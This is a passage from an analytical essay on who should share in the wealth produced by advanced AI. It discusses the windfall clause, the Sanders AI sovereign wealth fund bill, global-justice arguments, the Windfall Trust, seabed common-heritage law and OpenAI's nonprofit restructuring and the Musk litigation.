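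A shareholder is in a much stronger position. Dividends have to follow the terms of the shares, and a shareholder can sue directors who break their duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public benefit against profit. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue such a company in US courts if it neglected its mission. Under Delaware law, however, only stockholders can bring such a suit, and in a listed company they must hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A government would have to buy shares first, and the displaced translators, whom the mission might be meant to help, could not sue.

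Recipients have some informal power. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that Anthropic made its pledge amid growing public hostility to AI. Bostrom thinks fear of such hostility could give even a purely profit-seeking company a reason to provide public goods. But this pressure works only while the company needs the public's goodwill. A firm that no longer needed many workers or customers could ignore it.

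The best reply is that firms can make a voluntary promise quickly and then turn it into a contract. By the time a treaty or a legislative majority is in place, the winning firm may no longer have to agree to anything. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule out taxation, which they think might be better overall, and they would reduce a firm's obligations if tax and the clause together took too much. They see the clause as something firms could sign in the meantime.

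Whether the contract would hold is less certain. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student who set the project aside in 2023, finds weaknesses in both main remedies for a broken contract, which are damages and specific performance (a court order that the firm do what it promised). A court will not order specific performance of a promise for which the firm received nothing in return, so the clause would be weakest as a pure gift. Damages may not help much either, because if the firm breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, a judge may regard the lost payments as too speculative to count.

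The firm might then profit from breaking its promise. Suppose it owes $488 billion and there is a 30 per cent chance that a court will make it pay in full if it refuses. Refusing would cost it about $146 billion on average, plus legal fees. Paying would be cheaper only if the firm had a high chance of losing in court or faced a penalty on top of the debt. English courts may strike out a penalty that looks extravagant, and a sceptical judge might well see a sum this large that way.

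The analysis suggests that the other side should give the firm something in exchange, so that the promise is no longer a pure gift. The contract could also let a panel of experts, rather than a judge, decide how likely a windfall was. Perhaps the best option is for the firm to promise a special class of shares that nobody can buy elsewhere, since courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over something unique than to pay a sum of money. Even with these changes, if the firm sold its technology to an outside buyer who acted in good faith, the court would not undo the sale, and the buyer would owe the recipients nothing.

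A contract also needs a person or organisation to sign it for the recipients. If the firm chooses that signatory, the two can later agree to weaken the terms, and the recipients may have no way to stop them. OpenAI's restructuring showed that even a founding charitable mission can become the subject of negotiation. The recipients would be better protected if they chose the signatory themselves and the contract could not change without that signatory's consent. They would then have a representative, and the firm would no longer decide alone who shared in the gains.

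## Individuals as the parties: one country's citizens or everyone alive

Only people gain or suffer, so when a settlement makes a country or company richer, what matters is which people end up better off. Those who start from this premise treat governments and companies as agents that can negotiate, collect money and pay it out on people's behalf, but have no interests of their own that count.

On this view, a settlement that enriches only a country's ruling family leaves everyone else there no better off. Shareholders also count, but each counts only once, however many shares they own.

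Giving every individual a party's right to refuse is harder. If a settlement needed the consent of all 8.3 billion people alive, any one of them could block it or demand extra money to agree. Most individualist proposals therefore count each person's gain separately but let politicians or trustees consent on people's behalf. Some of these proposals cover the citizens or residents of the country where the AI companies have their headquarters, and others cover everyone alive.

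### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026 as a set of "intentionally early and exploratory" ideas, gives the national answer. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes its proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which would give "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no shares now. The fund would invest both in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, so citizens would still gain if most of the profit went to the adopters. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out who would pay for the fund.

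According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI wrote mostly about the United States but added that the solutions "must ultimately be global". OpenAI did not explain how a fund for citizens would come to include foreigners.

In 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a more specific plan, described in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026). Companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, and every adult American would receive cash and stock. At that rate the public would own half of a company after about 28 years, provided nobody sold. More recently, Altman proposed giving 5 per cent of OpenAI to a US fund, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (dpa-AFX, 2026). But *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a later report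 that he had privately rejected the idea, so it is unclear what OpenAI would contribute.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would instead take its 50 per cent of each company at once, in newly issued shares. If a company had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the government, and an investor who had owned 10 per cent would own 5 per cent. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would have to give the government an equal number, so it could not dilute the public's half.

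The tax would apply to businesses that earn more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other things would have to separate out their AI business first.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office values the fund at $7 trillion at current share prices, so the yearly payout of 5 per cent would be $350 billion. That is about $1,020 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States, or about $42 for each person alive.

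The smaller payment could still make more difference to the people who get it. A typical full-time American worker earns around $1,200 a week, so $1,020 is less than a week's pay. For someone who lives on $3 a day, $42 is two weeks' income.

Either payment would be hard to fund at first. Cameron points out that technology companies reinvest most of their profits, and that a 5 per cent payout is roughly ten times what their shares usually yield in cash. The fund could sell shares to cover the difference, but it would lose votes, and under the bill no payout may require a sale. The companies would then have to pay the money as dividends. Since the other shareholders would receive the same dividend on their half, the total would be about $700 billion a year.

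Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable. Sanders replied that the public would lose nothing, because the government would not be buying the shares. That is true, but the cheques would still need funding. If the companies paid dividends of 0.5 per cent, each person would get about $100 if only Americans were paid, or about $4 if everyone alive were.

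The bill's reasons for sharing apply to far more people than its payments do. According to its findings, AI derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", and the resulting wealth "must benefit humanity". But the money would go towards payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living for everyone "in the United States". These two groups also differ, since a Filipino nurse living in Houston belongs to the second but perhaps not the first. Congress would decide whether she received a payment.

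Congress would also decide how much to pay and in what form. Nobody would own a personal share of the fund, and a later Congress could spend the money on hospitals instead. A seven-member commission would represent Americans, voting the fund's shares and choosing company directors. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half the votes, the commission could usually block a proposal but would need at least one other shareholder to pass one.

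Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day, the last action BillTrack50 (2026) lists. Munis reported that it had no cosponsors. Donald Trump has also spoken of taking public stakes in AI companies, but according to Cameron, he said only "I might" to *TIME* in October.

### The case for putting compatriots first

One reason to pay Americans first is that their taxes support the universities, courts and power grids that AI companies use, and would cover unemployment benefits if AI put millions of people out of work. Another is that Americans live under the same laws. If a call-centre worker in Ohio loses her job under rules that her fellow citizens made, she can reasonably ask them to share the gains those rules helped produce.

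Democratic control is another reason. Americans can vote out a Congress that mismanages the fund, but no institution yet lets people vote out the managers of a world fund. A national fund also needs only one legislature's approval.

These are good reasons to pay Americans something, but weaker reasons to pay only Americans, because foreigners have contributed too. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at one billion. Even if every American is one of them, more than 650 million users live elsewhere.

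Foreigners would also help pay the Sanders tax. Norway's oil fund owns shares in thousands of companies, and its stake in any AI company the bill covers would fall by half. Norwegians would get no payment in return, and they can't vote for the Congress that would impose the tax.

A settlement can give compatriots priority and still leave something for others. About one person in ten worldwide, or 830 million people, lives on less than $3 a day. If the fund sent them a tenth of its $350 billion, each would get about $42, and each American would give up about $100 of the $1,020. The arguments from taxation and shared laws can justify a larger payment for Americans without ruling out this arrangement.

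Other critics think a national fund would give the government bad incentives. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). DeHaven also distinguishes the proposal from the funds of Norway and Alaska, which invest revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Zuckerman worries that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

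The same incentive could harm people abroad. If Brazil taxed American AI companies or made them pay Brazilian writers for training data, part of the cost would come out of Americans' dividends, so American voters would have a new reason to want their government to resist. A fund that included Brazilians would give people in both countries an interest in the companies' profits, though it would not remove this conflict.

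Bostrom objects that an AGI project owned by the US government would leave out nearly everyone who is not American. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on sharing AI wealth, makes the same objection in *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*.

### A claim to benefit for everyone

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no part in developing it. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which would be one of the companies owing the benefits.) They mean a benefit that people actually receive, not just an opportunity. By this standard, a free chatbot would do little for the two billion people without internet access.

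Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments and do not claim that any one is enough alone. The argument from human rights starts from the right to adequate food, health care, education and shelter. When a technology is the best feasible way to provide these, and governments fail to do so, the duty can pass to those who control the technology. They accept that this argument helps only people with unmet needs, and that the claim ends once those people have enough.

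The argument from beneficence has no such limit. If someone can do enormous good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it, and the owners of advanced AI may be in that position. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the sacrifice should be compared with the possible gain, so even billions of dollars might count as little. Philosophers who look at the absolute size of the sacrifice would disagree. A duty to help also doesn't necessarily give any particular person a claim to that help. A rich woman may have a duty to give to charity without any particular stranger having a right to her money.

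A third argument concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a high-income country, and neither child chose where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh infer that fortunate people should use technology to make these chances fairer. They describe the argument as global, and it does apply wherever people live. But under it, the unlucky seem to have claims while the lucky, probably including the accountant in Lyon, have duties.

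Developers also depend on what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the global tree of knowledge. Developers owe something back because they use ideas accumulated over millennia and the current work of miners, teachers and taxpayers in many countries. But young children have contributed nothing yet, and a remote island community may have contributed very little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could trace every contribution, so the best practical course is to make sure everyone benefits. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a miner in Congo, but it does not show that the children or the islanders have earned anything.

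The last argument is about the world economy. Trade rules, property law and sanctions affect nearly everyone, and few people can opt out of them. If such rules must be fair to the people who live under them, and the present ones are not, those who profit from them should help remedy the unfairness. This argument covers almost everyone in the world, but it depends on a disputed view of what justice requires between countries.

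Together the arguments make a strong case for paying the poor and a reasonable one for giving everyone something, but they do not support equal shares. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not ask for equal shares either. They accept that inventors may deserve more for their effort, skill and larger contributions, and that developers need a return to keep investing. They point out that the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that gives everyone a share in the benefits of science also protects the interests of inventors and authors.

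They reject a right to keep all the benefit. Their example is the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid the design for more than a century to protect their business, while women elsewhere died in childbirth. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat a claim to a say as a separate matter. They think people probably have one but do not argue for it. They do not insist on any method of sharing, so cash, public services and affordable products could all count, but they doubt that markets would be enough without help. A company could therefore satisfy their principle by providing something useful to people it had never consulted, who would be recipients but not necessarily parties.

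### Beitz, Pogge and Nagel

The argument from the world economy originates with Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, who object to Rawls's choice of peoples as the parties. Within a country, Rawls would not let a child's prospects depend on being born into a rich or poor family unless the arrangement could be justified to the poor. Beitz and Pogge see no reason to treat nationality differently, since nobody earns that either.

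They also worry about inequality within each people. A representative who speaks for a whole people can accept terms that raise its average income but leave its poorest members no better off. A representative who might turn out to speak for an engineer in Seattle or a fisherman in Bangladesh would consider how individuals fare. Beitz concludes that inequalities between people anywhere in the world should benefit the worst off, the rule Rawls proposed for a single society.

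The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in 2005 that full economic justice needs a common state. A state forces its citizens to obey laws that it makes in their name. Because citizens are subject to these laws and, in a sense, responsible for them, they can demand that the state justify the inequalities that result. People who don't share a state still owe one another help in emergencies ("some minimal concern", in a phrase that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote), but not a fair division of wealth.

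On Nagel's view, an American translator who loses her work to AI is entitled to ask her government why the gains went to shareholders, but a translator in Manila who loses hers to the same system can ask the United States only to save her from destitution.

Nagel is right that citizens have a special relationship with their own government, but governments also coerce foreigners. The United States decides who may cross its border and who may buy advanced chips, and its trade agreements shape the laws of other countries. Nagel thought this kind of power did not create the same obligations, because nobody exercises it in the name of the people affected. That seems an odd reason to owe them less, since a government could then avoid obligations to foreigners by never claiming to act for them.

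Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a position between the two. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, who defend it, argue that cooperation across borders creates duties that go beyond emergency aid but fall short of what citizens owe each other. This position fits AI fairly well, because the translator in Manila may have supplied training data and bought the product. That would give her a stronger claim than a stranger has, even if she and the company's owners have never lived under the same government.

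A settlement could also change her position. If a treaty created a body that taxed AI companies in the name of everyone alive, people would be closer to having the common authority that Nagel requires, and they could demand that it treat them fairly. Nagel's argument is therefore a better objection to the claim that foreigners already have equal shares than to a plan for an institution that would give them a share.

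### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust began as an attempt to design a fund for everyone alive. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund in which "everyone born on earth would be entitled to a share". The money might come from AI companies that had signed the windfall clause. The fund would pay the poorest people first and, as it grew, raise the minimum income until everyone was covered.

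Starting with the poorest makes a limited fund much more useful. The $350 billion a year that would give everyone alive $42 would give each person in the poorest tenth about $420, or 140 days' income for someone on $3 a day. But most people would wait for their payment, perhaps for decades, and voters in rich countries might not support a fund that paid them nothing for so long.

Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the trust, set out the design in more detail in *The Missing Institution*. She doubts that the windfall clause would raise enough, because companies can move or reinvest their profits to stay below its threshold. She considers three other sources: shares in AI companies, government taxes, and payments from firms that replace many of their workers with AI. Each depends on someone agreeing to pay. For example, companies would have to give up shares before investors knew which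 of them would make the most money.

Yelizarova wants people to have a legal claim to their payments, so that a government cannot cancel them in a bad year. Her model is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects the payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they grow up. But the tribe already had a membership roll, a government and courts when it set up the scheme. A world fund would have to identify billions of people, including many with no birth certificate, and find a court that would enforce their claims.

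The settlement would also have to decide whether people could sell their claims. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme because its government explained the vouchers to the public and its economy was more stable. A ban on sales would keep people from selling for too little, though a mother with a sick child might reasonably prefer money now.

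An early project summary in Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* lists several legal forms to investigate, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and an Islamic *waqf*, or perpetual charitable endowment. The founders had not chosen one, and no fund is paying anyone yet.

In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit, which has since concentrated on research and policy advice. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* collects policy proposals and announces plans to help individual countries prepare for economic disruption. In August 2026 OpenAI gave the organisation a grant for working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and for another on international coordination. It was one of 14 grants totalling $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each. This work is useful,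 but it mostly goes through national governments, and OpenAI, which now helps fund it, is also one of the most likely payers into the fund.

### What people think about sharing

Most Americans support the national answer. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a June survey that asked about moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. According to Diamant, support was still 64 per cent when the polling firm, Verasight, told people that Sanders backed the idea.

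The best evidence on a worldwide fund comes from *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries that the Collective Intelligence Project ran with the Windfall Trust. Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46 per cent answered that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32 per cent chose compensation for lost jobs, the most common answer in Europe and in the Middle East and North Africa. Only 13 per cent thought people should be paid because companies had used their data.

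Shared knowledge crosses borders, and many respondents seemed to reason that way. When asked which regions a fund should serve first, 64 per cent chose the poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty. Most also wanted the money to bypass governments, with about 67 per cent preferring cash sent straight to people and only 9 per cent preferring government grants or better public services. More than half distrusted their own government.

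Once the fund operated worldwide, 69 per cent wanted a large representative council to run it. But 48 per cent would choose the council's members mainly for their expertise, and 34 per cent would elect them. Many people who wanted everyone to benefit were apparently willing to let others make the decisions.

The respondents were not typical of the world's population. The organisers recruited them online, two thirds were under 35, and people without reliable internet access could not take part. The questions about distribution also assumed a global fund, so respondents could favour foreigners without giving up a payment of their own.

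Broader polls suggest some willingness to make that sacrifice. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), 55 per cent of people worldwide agreed that their country should cooperate on global challenges even if it had to compromise on national interests. The figure was 81 per cent in India but only 34 per cent in Japan. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour is internationalism back* (2026) found growing support for spending taxes on global problems. Neither result was about AI, and endorsing cooperation in general is easier than accepting a smaller payment. None of these surveys appears to have tested whether Americans would take $42 instead of $1,020 so that everyone else could have $42 too.

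## Humanity as a whole as the party

A settlement that treats each person as a separate party has to set each person's share. Another settlement could make humanity the single owner of the gains, or of some part of them, and have an institution manage them for everyone. Nobody would then have to decide whether a Norwegian's claim is larger than a Kenyan's, or trace what each of them contributed.

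The case for treating humanity as a whole as the party starts from things that no living person or present-day nation created, such as the ocean floor, writing and arithmetic, and that therefore belong to no one in particular. AI developers draw on a similar inheritance when they train models on centuries of text. Common ownership would avoid dividing the proceeds by nationality, which would reward people for where they were born, or by wealth, which would reward those who could afford shares.

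If humanity as a whole is the party, its share can pay for things that can't be divided among individuals. The charity that controls OpenAI held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, or roughly $20 for each person alive. Few people in rich countries would notice an extra $20, but the whole sum could pay for years of work on tuberculosis, which would help anyone who might catch it.

Humanity's common ownership of the knowledge that AI companies used supports a claim to a share of the gains, but not necessarily to all of them. If villagers own a wheat field in common and a baker turns the wheat into bread, they can ask to be paid for the wheat, but the baker also supplied the oven and the work. AI companies likewise supplied chips, engineers and electricity, and common ownership of the knowledge doesn't determine how large humanity's share should be.

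### One claim instead of 8.3 billion

Naming humanity as the party covers the same people as naming each person, but it gives them different rights. Suppose a fund holds $83 billion. If each person has a separate, equal claim, a woman in Lagos who gets nothing can complain that she is owed $10. If humanity owns the fund, its managers may spend all of it on a tuberculosis vaccine. She could complain only if they misused the money, and her complaint would be the same as anyone else's. She would have no share to sell, borrow against or refuse to give up.

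Treating humanity as a single owner also changes what counts as a gain. A settlement might cost 100 million displaced workers $1,000 each and produce $1 trillion of medical benefits for other people. This is a Pareto improvement if humanity is the only party, because the benefits exceed the losses by $900 billion, but not if each person is a party, because the workers lose. The managers could follow a rule against sacrificing some people for others, but only if someone wrote it into their instructions.

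### The deep seabed

The fullest legal attempt to make humanity an owner concerns the ocean floor beyond national waters, parts of which are covered with potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that countries with the right technology would divide this seabed among themselves. Three years later the General Assembly, with the United States voting in favour, declared it the "common heritage of mankind", a resource that belongs to humanity and that an institution manages for everyone's benefit.

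The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this principle into treaty law in 1982. No state may claim any part of the deep seabed, which is about half of the world's ocean floor. The rights to its minerals are "vested in mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority acts on humanity's behalf. A mining company needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract from the Authority. The Authority must share the financial benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

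Under the 1982 rules, humanity would have both run mines and collected payments. Each applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would reserve one of the two sites for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Member states would help finance the Enterprise's first mine, and contractors would have to make their technology available to it. A production ceiling would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

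President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, as did Britain and West Germany. To bring in the rich countries, governments rewrote its seabed mining rules in 1994. They dropped the compulsory technology transfers, the production ceiling and the duty to finance the Enterprise, the International Seabed Authority's mining company, which would now have to begin through joint ventures. They also gave groups of states a veto in the Authority's 36-member Council. Large consumers of the metals hold four seats, and any three of them can block a major decision. One of the four is reserved for the United States, if it joins, because it had the world's largest economy when the Convention took effect in 1994.

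Governments had reduced what humanity would get partly to please the United States, which signed the 1994 agreement but is still outside the system because the Senate never approved it. Several other rich countries did join, including Germany, France, Japan and Britain between 1994 and 1997. Their companies might otherwise have mined outside the system.

Governments negotiated the new terms without seeking humanity's consent, and they also choose the Council. Even where humanity is the legal owner, states consent on its behalf, and an unelected government has as much authority to do so as an elected one.

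### The American licences

Congress passed its own seabed mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, in 1980. Under the Act, the United States claims no ownership of the international seabed and treats mining there as a freedom open to every country, like fishing on the high seas. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the Act. He also asked them to study a way of sharing the benefits internationally. Such sharing could make other countries recipients without requiring their consent.

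The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. Its subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that NOAA, the US ocean agency, has since certified the company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office. The Center and a Hawaiian conservation group sued on 30 September. They argue that NOAA broke the Act by withholding environmental studies and other documents from the public. The suit relies on US transparency rules, so a win would not establish that humanity owns the nodules.

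*The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 9 November 2026) reported that the company expected NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reported that another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had passed an earlier stage of review in June. No company has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so the Authority has no mining revenue to share.

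These applications are separate from the exploration leases in Tomassoni (2026), *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. A private company bid $6 million for those leases, which cover 31.5 million acres. They are in US federal waters, where humanity has no legal claim to the minerals.

The Authority's members can make an American licence less valuable. The Convention forbids them to recognise rights to seabed minerals that a company acquires outside its rules. If The Metals Company sent nodules to a smelter in Japan, the Japanese government would have to decide whether to turn them away. But the members cannot cancel the licence, and the Convention's seabed court has no jurisdiction over the United States, which never joined.

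The United States can therefore weaken humanity's ownership of the seabed just by offering companies another licence, without abolishing the Authority or claiming the seabed for itself. Even an unused American licence could help a company bargain, because the Authority would risk losing the company if it asked for a high royalty.

Common ownership would be harder to establish for AI gains than for the seabed. Governments declared the seabed common before anyone had mined it, but companies already own the most advanced AI models and the chips that run them. A treaty that made those assets the property of humanity would take them from their owners, and the United States or China could refuse to apply it at home.

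### OpenAI's duty to humanity

A company can name humanity as its beneficiary without a treaty. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. According to a January 2026 court ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, they wanted a foundation to own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to put someone else's interests before one's own.

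By 2017 the founders thought donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property there. Investors' returns had a ceiling of more than $250 billion in total, according to the ruling. The nonprofit, as humanity's representative, would share in the profits only above that ceiling, but its claim had no upper limit.

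In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent. Microsoft got 27 per cent, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

The table compares the two arrangements on the assumptions that the old ceiling stayed at $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received everything above it, and the foundation keeps exactly 26 per cent.

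| Total profit paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the old ceiling | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does better with shares if OpenAI is very successful, but much worse if AI produces the kind of windfall a settlement would be meant to share. The real loss is probably smaller than the table shows, because later investors had negotiated higher limits on their returns. Microsoft's limit on its $10 billion investment of 2023 started at $60 billion and was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, reaching about $372 billion after ten increases. The foundation can also sell its new shares now, and it will receive more if the company reaches a valuation target.

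Two state attorneys general could have opposed the exchange in court. OpenAI had first planned to free the business from the nonprofit's oversight altogether. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company dropped that plan after pressure from Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. Jennings hired a financial adviser to examine the replacement. She then agreed not to object, on conditions that included the following:

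- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A foundation committee can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.

Jennings's office explained that the attorney general represents a Delaware nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". But only the voters of Delaware, a state of about one million people, can remove her. The electorates of Delaware and California together are drawn from about half of one per cent of the world's population. The concessions Bonta secured included a promise that OpenAI would remain in California (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). That is good for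 California's taxpayers, but it is hard to see how it helps a farmer in Gansu.

Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* and announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to reducing the risks of AI. A tax filing obtained by the New York Times put the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or half a cent for each person alive. The restructuring had closed only two months before the year ended, so that figure is weak evidence of how much the foundation will eventually give. Its directors will decide the amount without a vote by humanity as a whole.

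### What the coalitions object to

More than fifty nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups belong to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. Two of its members, Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, set out its concerns in Bracy (2026), *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. OpenAI's foundation controls the company through a special share, separate from its 26 per cent stake, so it could sell the whole stake and still choose the board. The coalition told the US securities regulator that investors needed to know this. The separation benefits humanity by letting the foundation raise money without giving up control, but it would also let the foundation keep its authority over OpenAI after humanity had lost its share of the profits.

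Other critics doubt that the foundation is independent enough to use its power. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review published a year after the restructuring, found that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the second director to serve only the foundation, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The review also objects that Altman, who sits on both boards, has more than $2 billion invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, and that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission.

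OpenAI has met the condition about separate directors, as the review acknowledges. Two directors can ask awkward questions, but they can be outvoted by the other nine, who also have duties to a company that needs to attract investors. The foundation is still in a stronger position than Anthropic's planned fund, which Anthropic would own. The coalitions can mostly only ask officials to act. Bracy reports that California's attorney general has confirmed a continuing investigation of OpenAI.

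### Why humanity cannot sue

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees, to sue as well, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. It did not extend this right to the general public, because it wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. According to the ruling on FindLaw, those who can now sue are the attorney general or another suitable official, a trustee, the settlor (the donor whose gift created the trust) and anyone else with a special interest.

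Being human does not give someone the special interest needed to sue, because everyone is human. A girl in an Azerbaijani village bears her share of the risk from OpenAI's models, but she has no more right to bring a case than any other stranger. If being human were enough, 8.3 billion people could sue OpenAI, some because it released models too quickly and others because it released them too slowly. Humanity cannot sue in its own name either, because it is not a legal person and no body can hire a lawyer for it or decide whether to accept an offer.

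Musk could sue because he had given OpenAI about $38 million. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that he lacked standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. It said in part that the money had passed through other charitable funds, so it was no longer his when it reached OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in January 2026, holding that Musk had standing both as a settlor and through a special interest, even though he had given through an intermediary.

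Musk and OpenAI still disputed whether a trust existed. Fortune (2025) had reported that Gonzalez Rogers expected the case to depend on this question and was inclined to block OpenAI's original plan if a trust did exist. Musk claimed he gave the money on condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and publish its technology openly. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the gifts came with no conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026). The case therefore depended on private dealings between a few founders, though OpenAI's mission concerned everyone.

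Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and dismantle the for-profit business. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on profit. OpenAI replied that the for-profit business had existed since 2019, according to the Daily Journal.

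The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Unless the appeal succeeds, the $150 billion claim has failed because one donor waited too long to sue, even though the money would have gone to a foundation meant to benefit everyone. The attorneys general, who officially represent humanity's interest, were not parties to the case and can still act. But if they decide that a breach is not worth pursuing, almost nobody else can pursue it.

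### Whether a trustee's consent is enough

A settlement requires the consent of its parties, and humanity has no way to give or withhold consent. One could conclude that humanity is only a recipient, and that the real parties are the governments, directors and officials who act in its name.

Trust law suggests how someone who can't negotiate could still be a party to a deal. If a baby inherits a house, she can't read or reject a buyer's offer, but her trustee can. If the trustee sells the house cheaply to a friend, a court can remove him and make him repay the loss. The baby is a party to the sale in a meaningful sense, because it required the agreement of someone who had to act for her alone. Humanity could be a party in the same way if its trustee is free to refuse, has no competing loyalties and can be held to account.

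The existing trustees meet these conditions only in part. The attorneys general could refuse OpenAI's plan, which led the company to change it, but they also answer to local voters. The foundation's directors can replace the company's board, but most of them also sit on that board. The Seabed Authority can deny a company a contract, but it cannot stop the United States from licensing the same company.

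The comparison with a baby is also limited. She needs a trustee because she cannot yet judge an offer, and she takes over the house when she grows up. Most people are adults who can already judge an offer and lack only an institution for deciding together, so a trustee who never consults them treats them as if they could not judge for themselves.

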